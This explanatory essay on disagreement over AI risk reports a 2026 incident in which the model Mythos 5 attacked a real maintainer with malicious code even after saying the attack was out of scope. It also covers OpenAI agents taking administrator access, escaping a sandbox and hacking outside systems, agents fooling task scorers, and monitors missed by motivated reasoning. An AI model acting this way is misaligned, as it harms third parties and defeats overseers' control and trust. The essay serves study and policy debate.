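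Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken about that, the attack would be an error of the kind the tool view expects. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident:

1. A model on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and works on from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
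2. They made up to 16 edits to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

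So a lack of information does not explain the attack. A direct prohibition made far more difference than evidence of harm, but relying on prohibitions is a poor basis for safety because nobody can list in advance everything a system must not do.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards the conclusion that lets it carry on. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the situation was a simulation, whereas a model that was merely confused should sometimes err in the other direction. However, the maintainer really was human, so invalid arguments for that true conclusion would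 have been harder to spot.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack. The models may have behaved this way because alignment training carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic's chat-based training of Claude 4 had failed in much the same way.

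The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. eWeek reports that an Anthropic assessment also found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with an earlier Mythos model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these improvements come from better training or from models noticing that they are being tested. AISI's researchers think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it wrote more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment.

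The replay has the same difficulty because everything in it is simulated, so a model that doubts the maintainer exists is now right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They also put the prohibition in a summary, whereas models would usually get such limits from a user or developer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into outside systems. All four happened in tests run by one partner, which had told Claude that it had no internet access when, by mistake, it did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search is good evidence that severe cases are rare, but weaker evidence about what the models would do if they had the chance, because fewer than 2 per cent of the transcripts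 showed enough sign of internet access to reach the second stage. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

A model that rarely misbehaves can still pose a high risk. In April Anthropic said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model but probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* repeats the company's comparison of the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients end up in more dangerous places.

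### Monitoring

Most of what people know about motives in these incidents comes from reading what the models wrote while they worked. This evidence may become less useful, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, according to Anthropic's interpretability team. That ability is not in itself a sign of hidden aims, since a tool would also gain it as it improved. But the less a model writes down, the harder it is to tell whether it is hiding an aim.

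Motivated reasoning can mislead even a monitor that reads it, because it offers an apparently innocent explanation. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the earlier incidents for this reason, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

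### Goals learned from reward

Companies train agents by rewarding those that complete tasks, and a program called a scorer usually decides which ones have. An agent that tricks the scorer gets the same reward as one that does the work, so training can strengthen cheating along with skill. This explains why 97 of the 100 agents were interested in the scorer and cared far more about fooling it than about fooling people. It also fits an earlier finding by METR (2025) that models cheated in its tests although they were aware that users did not want them to.

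If this reading is right, stronger models will find scoring flaws that weaker ones miss, and their misconduct will move to wherever the checks are weakest. Punishing detected cheating could also favour cheating that is harder to detect.

It leaves open whether reward produces a lasting goal. Training might leave only a set of habits, such as persistence and looking for shortcuts, that appear when the model has a task to finish. Or a model trained on enough different tasks might acquire a general aim of scoring well. It would then have a reason to gain control of the scoring and keep people from interfering, which is what proponents of the agent view fear. The July agents behaved as either account would predict.

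### Imitation and role-play

Language models learn from human writing that includes many stories about hackers and disobedient machines, so a misbehaving model may be imitating them. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, offer a philosophical version of this explanation in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the context has begun. They think the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a general intelligence that can't see when an order has become absurd. In their view, a truly general intelligence would stop and ask what the order was for. They think the Hugging Face attack shows the limit of AI's generality, though they agree that AI poses risks.

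The weak point in Archer and Suhendra's argument is the assumption that a system able to question an order would stop. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this, and some agents in the July transcripts asked whether the attack was ethical and in scope, and then took part. Archer and Suhendra could answer that this was just more of the plot, but then nothing a model wrote could count as evidence against their argument.

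A more testable version is that the models were playing a part. Competitors in a hacking contest expect the organisers to have planted everything they find, and Mythos 5's talk of "personas" is consistent with that. The replay fits this explanation less well, because the model still attacked after 16 edits changed the story, although the rest of the summary still described an attack in progress. If the explanation is right, stronger models will play their parts more convincingly, and an attack made while playing a part will still harm its victim. Their behaviour will also still depend on the setting, so the same model might be ruthless in a contest and harmless in an accounts department.

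### Engineering failure

Both incidents involved plain mistakes. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a shared store through which they could communicate, and AISI connected a model without safeguards to the internet. LeCun blames this kind of mistake, badly designed sandboxes, for the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, incidents will become rarer as companies repair their test environments, however capable the models are.

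OpenAI had already tried to repair the store after its agents gained administrator access to it in late June and caused an outage on 4 July. The company paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw and replaced the store with a clean copy, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were leaving messages again the next day. They then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw, according to OpenAI's technical report. Better engineering can still prevent escapes, since a well-isolated system has no such flaws to find. But faults in a sandbox don't explain why so many agents looked for a way out, or why an agent that knew the attack was out of scope continued.

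### Experiments that would separate the readings

These explanations can all be partly true. Reward might supply the persistence, imitation the manner, and bad engineering the opportunity. Several experiments, run in properly isolated environments, would show how much each contributes:

- **Offer the score.** Researchers could tell agents halfway through an impossible task that they have already passed. Agents that want only the score should stop. Agents that are playing a part might carry on, and so might any that want access for its own sake. The July agents already had a flag that would have passed, so telling them so would have been a simple version of this test.
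- **Compare stages of training.** If imitation is responsible, a model should behave this way before reinforcement learning begins, given the same opening. If reward is responsible, the behaviour should grow during that training, and grow most in a copy trained on tasks with faulty scoring.
- **Change the setting.** The same impossible task and the same loophole could appear in bookkeeping instead of hacking. Imitation predicts much less cheating there. Reward predicts about as much, provided there is still a score.
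- **Repair one fault at a time.** If the misconduct stops when the tasks become possible and the rules clear, engineering was most of the problem. If models go on looking for shortcuts they don't need, it wasn't.
- **Follow one system across unrelated tasks.** Each task would include a chance to gain something useful later, such as a password, at a small cost to the work in hand. A system that took such chances whatever the task, and used what it had gained in later ones, would be showing a lasting goal.

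Only the last experiment tests the agent view's central claim directly, and neither July inquiry included a similar one. A good result would also be hard to interpret if the model recognised the test, as Opus 5.5 may have done. Some of the comparisons require copies of a model from different stages of its training, so outsiders can't make them. METR couldn't put questions to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers can't use it either.

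## Who holds which position, and why

People who picture AI as a tool tend to think its dangers are overstated, while people who picture it as an agent tend to want more caution. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found this pattern in a survey of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and roughly ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study.

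Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
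| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
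| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field calls the two clusters of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster expect AI to have no goals of its own, trust that it can be switched off and want AGI sooner. People in the second expect AI to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. The clusters are loose, and many people hold a mixture of views. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both. They may have had in mind disasters that weaker AI could cause.

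These percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. Nine in ten people did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Field published the results in February 2025, before the mathematical proofs of 2026, so fewer of his respondents might now say that AGI is too far away.

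### Unfamiliarity and concern

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Those who knew the term well were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29 per cent against 41). The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 per cent of those who knew this term well thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

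The survey can't show this, because the cause could run the other way. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about it, and someone who finds the idea silly has little reason to learn its terms. Most astronomers know little of the vocabulary of astrology, but that is not why they reject it. A third factor could also produce both the familiarity and the fear, since a student whose friends work on AI safety will probably pick up their terms and their worries.

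The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Field's averages imply a stronger correlation, roughly −0.4, between that belief and being a safety researcher. A handful of people in the sample from one fellowship could therefore account for much of the first correlation.

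Field's survey included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about technological dangers, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The warnings had no significant effect. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and a five-minute text may be too little to change an expert's mind.

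A longer event did change some minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from around 50 to around 70 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

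So hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least briefly. But before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave no higher estimates than people who knew less, which is some evidence against the idea that people are calm because they know little. Self-selection may have hidden a link between knowledge and worry, since people who thought the subject ridiculous probably stayed at home.

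### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at arguments instead of vocabulary. Their study, which they first posted in December 2025, uses 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers. Language models did the analysis:

1. They extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's effects, with the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unstated.
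2. They labelled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement.
3. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and looked for premises that contradicted each other.
4. They separated root disagreements from those that would vanish if the speakers settled a root.

Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40.1 per cent were about cause and effect, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, and only 11.1 per cent about values. Present facts made up nearly 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements, so guests cited many facts that their opponents did not dispute.

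LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, while Yampolskiy replies that countermeasures won't help if humanity can't recover from the first failure.

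The study compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, but these came from only 193 conclusions, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, though this check did not cover the later step of finding contradictions. Podcast guests may also leave out the values that matter most to them. The study used models to try to fill such gaps, and they classified 42.5 per cent of the guests' value judgements as unstated.

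Values probably matter more in the dispute over whether superhuman AI is a distraction. Bristow and colleagues think alignment researchers mainly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while critics of present-day AI give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. People with these different priorities could agree on every probability and still want to spend a budget differently.

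### Eight weeks of argument

If the disagreement is mostly about forecasts and causes, patient discussion might narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

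Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussion did not cause all of this movement. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

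Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. The organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. Questions about economic effects and progress in many capabilities would narrow the gap even less, so the test scores of 2026 might not have changed these people's views much.

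Both sides gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- how hard it would be to kill everyone;
- how well society would respond.

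The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants began with the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

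The gap looks smaller on other measures. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excluded a populous world permanently controlled by AI. When the organisers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the medians were 30 and 40 per cent. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face break-in.

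This stubbornness also appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with an opponent said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### Profession and community

Expertise in AI does not by itself make people worried. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts rated 71 possible developments as less risky and more useful than 1,100 members of the public did, although the experts also thought them more likely to happen within ten years. People who build a technology may understand its limits better, or they may have chosen the work because they already liked the technology. Safety researchers often choose their field because they are already worried, so a survey of either group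 partly reflects the views that led people to join it.

People also learn from their colleagues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on reputation and a risk that members would come to think alike. They also thought this small group had outsized influence on policy.

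Such closeness makes agreement weaker evidence. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 100 people and r at 0.5, that is about two. This also applies to superforecasters, who share a method and often a starting point. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because a change by trusted peers would signal new evidence, rather than because participants wanted to conform.

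The community people come from also explains less about what they want to do. Amodei and Lifland both come from circles that have worried about AI for years, yet they disagree about a pause.

### Money

Critics often say that AI companies warn about their own products for profit. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* argues that the rules Altman and Zuckerberg were asking for would protect large companies from start-ups because they would be expensive to follow. If profit explains the warnings, people should issue them when doing so makes them money and stop when it loses them money.

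The behaviour of company heads partly fits an explanation based on commercial interest. Several signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which required nothing of them. None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though they may have thought a prohibition unworkable. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but it also gained a reputation for caution, and its shares rose after it announced a pause in releases.

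The charge fits individuals less well. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, though at 75 he was near retirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon also resigned from Anthropic before giving his warning.

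People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Andreessen invests in AI companies. LeCun's company is a bet that language models are a dead end, but he was already saying so at Meta, while his employer was spending heavily on them. Gebru, who regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google said she had resigned.)

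Non-profit researchers have interests too. Donors who worry about AI pay many of their salaries. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 collaboration and helped find its worried participants.

### Party and public opinion

Political identity has so far explained little about who worries. Bristow and colleagues note that some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously, while others on both sides dismiss it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly.

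That 22-point gap may be new. In a poll that YouGov (2026) finished on 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Between the two polls, Trump rejected the companies' calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the pollsters worded their questions differently, so only a repeat of the same question could show a real change. Overall opinion was much the same in February, when 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

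About eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Thirty-nine per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

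These answers don't show that most Americans fear extinction. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he mainly worried about losing his job, and a teacher worried about children. Someone can think AI is moving too fast for any of these reasons, so supporters of a ban can't count all 64 per cent as allies.

### Motive and truth

Someone's motive for making a claim affects how much their word counts as evidence, but it does not change whether the claim is true. For example, a company that sells fire insurance profits when people fear fires, but fires do destroy houses.

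Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real. A spokesman whose job is to warn about it would do so whether or not it was real, so his warning should neither raise nor lower that estimate. Now suppose an employee would lose her job by speaking, and is five times as likely to speak if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her warning should raise the estimate to about 36 per cent. Even that assumes she is well placed to know, because her willingness to lose her job shows that she is sincere, and sincere people are often wrong.

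Motives matter much more when a company controls the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of the company's research speed, than when outsiders can check the argument. Anyone can examine the reasoning behind instrumental convergence or repeat LeCun's calculation about a child's eyes, whoever pays the author.

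## What each position does to research and law

People's views about superhuman AI also affect which research they would fund and which laws they would support. The table shows the usual pattern. Entries marked "inferred" are based on a position's arguments, not on anything its holders have said or done.

| Position | Research it funds first | Rules it wants | Rules it opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
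| Far off, or the wrong worry | New methods such as world models; studies of bias, privacy and working conditions | Liability and outside audits for harm AI does now | Laws written mainly for future superintelligence (inferred) |
| Stays under human control | Monitoring and resilience | Audits and DNA-order screening; for some executives, nothing new | Strict limits on who may have a capability |
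| Welcome it | More capable AI, especially for medicine (inferred) | Less regulation | Pauses and most other causes of delay |
| Solvable engineering problem | Alignment and interpretability | Mandatory testing, access for evaluators | A halt to development |
| Staged release | Tests for dangerous abilities, studies of real use | Checks between steps, incident reporting (inferred) | A ban on all new releases (inferred) |
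| Stop or slow | Ways to verify a slowdown | Limits on computing power or capability growth | Voluntary promises in place of law (inferred) |

Many people support measures from more than one position. Amodei, for example, funds alignment research and wants both mandatory testing and limits on how fast capabilities grow.

### Money and staff

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. The sum is not a budget for resilience alone, and Zaremba does not say in *Resilience in the age of AI* how much will go to each.

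Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, connects the programme to a change of mind. OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now thinks society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise. The resilience programme has four parts:

- preventing engineered pandemics;
- protecting important organisations that can't afford strong cybersecurity;
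- making AI models safe, which includes alignment research and independent evaluation;
- studying how AI affects young people.

The first two match what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, the third is ordinary safety research, and the fourth concerns harm that AI may be doing now. Critics of the industry could still object that a foundation whose wealth comes from OpenAI is choosing the questions.

The foundation has so far spent little of that wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Its grants have since grown quickly. OpenAI says the foundation has approved $1 billion in the past eight months and paid out several hundred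 million. When Zaremba wrote, it was finalising more than $130 million for resilience. Even if the whole $1 billion counted towards the promised $25 billion, keeping that promise would take almost 17 years at this pace. That is too slow for anyone who expects superhuman AI within a few years, though the foundation says it is still expanding.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) explains why early spending matters for critical infrastructure. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper describes the same pattern with AI and recommends that operators build in protection before changing course becomes too expensive.

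*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is transferring more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved indefinitely. The new group includes several senior leaders, according to Nolan. Transferring staff shifts the balance between safety and capabilities more than hiring does, because it also takes people away from making models more capable. But Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so losing 100 people may slow that work less than it once would have.

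In his November essay, Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards the laws he wants, so the link between his views and the transfer is documented. Public pressure may also have contributed, though only the timing suggests it. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, 11 days before the announcement. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

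Donors have to choose between alignment research and efforts to slow AI down. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated the choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and ended much closer together than they began. If 1,000 researchers have five years before superhuman AI arrives, they can do 5,000 researcher-years of work. Hiring another 100 adds 500 researcher-years, and so does a six-month delay, so a donor can ask which would cost less. This comparison treats every year as equally productive, but if Amodei is right that better models make alignment research more fruitful, extra time at the end is worth more than extra staff now.

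### From disclosure to approval

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains how his views shaped the laws Anthropic supported. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless work and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write stricter rules.

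In early 2026, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that this sequence was too slow. California passed SB 53 almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. He has since concluded that disclosure is not enough, and now compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Outside testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

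The main laws and proposals range from disclosure rules to direct limits on development. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers the proposals in Congress. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) covers the White House agreement. The last column of the table is inferred, since a legislator can vote for any of these measures without a view on superhuman AI.

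| Measure | Main content | Status in early December 2026 | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Staged release |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Staged release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large developers | Signed in July 2026, audits from 2028 | Solvable engineering problem |
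| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, outside auditors, oversight by company boards | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Stays under human control |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed | Staged release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on capability growth | Discussion draft | Stop or slow |

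Reporting rules depend on a company's own monitoring, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, did not know what its agents were doing at Hugging Face. Yearly audits will be slow compared with releases. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November, so a yearly auditor can check the company's procedures but can hardly examine every model before the next one replaces it.

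Approval before release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but it does not prevent harm while the developer is still testing the model. Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Rules about internal use would have been more relevant, such as the SAFE AI Act's evaluators or the risk assessments Amodei wants for internal training runs.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these measures that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. On Lifland and Kokotajlo's February estimate, AI might already be well on the way to superintelligence by then.

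A third federal proposal, the revised FRONTIER Act, would set no binding safety standards. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Companies policing themselves

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September. It describes four layers of control:

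1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

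Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and called the accord morally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company could legally ignore a critical audit even though it had promised not to.

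Signing the accord is weak evidence of a person's position. Huang had said that no new laws were necessary and Amodei wants several, but both could sign because the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

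### The June export-control order

The same administration had used much stronger powers in June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order from that month, which planned a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

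This episode is hard to match to one position. People who favour staged release want someone outside the company to be able to stop a model, but they usually also want to know the tests in advance. Amodei's proposal would limit the government's power to the four dangers he names and include protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published criteria would help a company prepare and let outsiders check the reasons for an order.

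### China as a reason for speed

American policy often treats AI as a contest with China. The full title of the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with "Winning the Race". Pendleton and colleagues write that few guardrails have emerged, and point to Americans' reflexive opposition to regulation and a widespread wish for technological dominance.

A government that believes leadership in AI matters still has to decide how fast to go. Amodei holds this belief strongly, writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, yet he wants American companies to slow down. Lifland, who also worries about losing to China, wants them to pause.

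The administration has not consistently put the race first either. Amodei supports two bills that would tighten export controls, MATCH and OVERWATCH. Early in 2026 Transformer called the administration's opposition a big hurdle for OVERWATCH, and noted reports that China had allowed three of its companies to buy more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. People who favour such sales can argue that America leads by spreading its technology abroad. Amodei rejects this because he thinks AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to telecommunications. The June order is also hard to explain by a desire for speed alone, since it took a leading American company's best models off the market.

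### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The case is an early test of Zuckerberg's claim that AI companies already face enough liability to make them careful.

Evidence suggests that OpenAI had warning. Its agents had already caused trouble in its internal software store, and Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI can argue that the agents escaped through a separate flaw it did not know about. A court might still find that a company should expect unknown flaws when it has tens of thousands of agents practise hacking.

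If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to isolate their tests better, even without a new statute. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### Shared measures and conflicts

People in nearly every camp support outside evaluation, for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want audits because they trust ordinary engineering controls. Alignment researchers want auditors to look for faults that a company has missed, and people who favour a slowdown want proof that rivals are keeping their promises. Critics of present harm want auditors to find discrimination. The White House accord includes outside auditors, even though the administration prefers self-regulation.

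This agreement covers the principle but not the details. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board. Amodei wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, and a bad result could stop a release (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Auditors may hesitate to criticise whoever they depend on, which is the company if it hires them and the government if it licenses them.

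Incident reporting also appeals to several groups. Supporters of staged release need to know what went wrong at the previous step, and supporters of a pause hope that reports of serious failures will persuade the public. People who think AI will stay under human control can expect the reports to show that most failures are manageable. But rules about "critical safety incidents" are unlikely to reveal much about biased hiring software, so they offer less to people who consider superintelligence a distraction.

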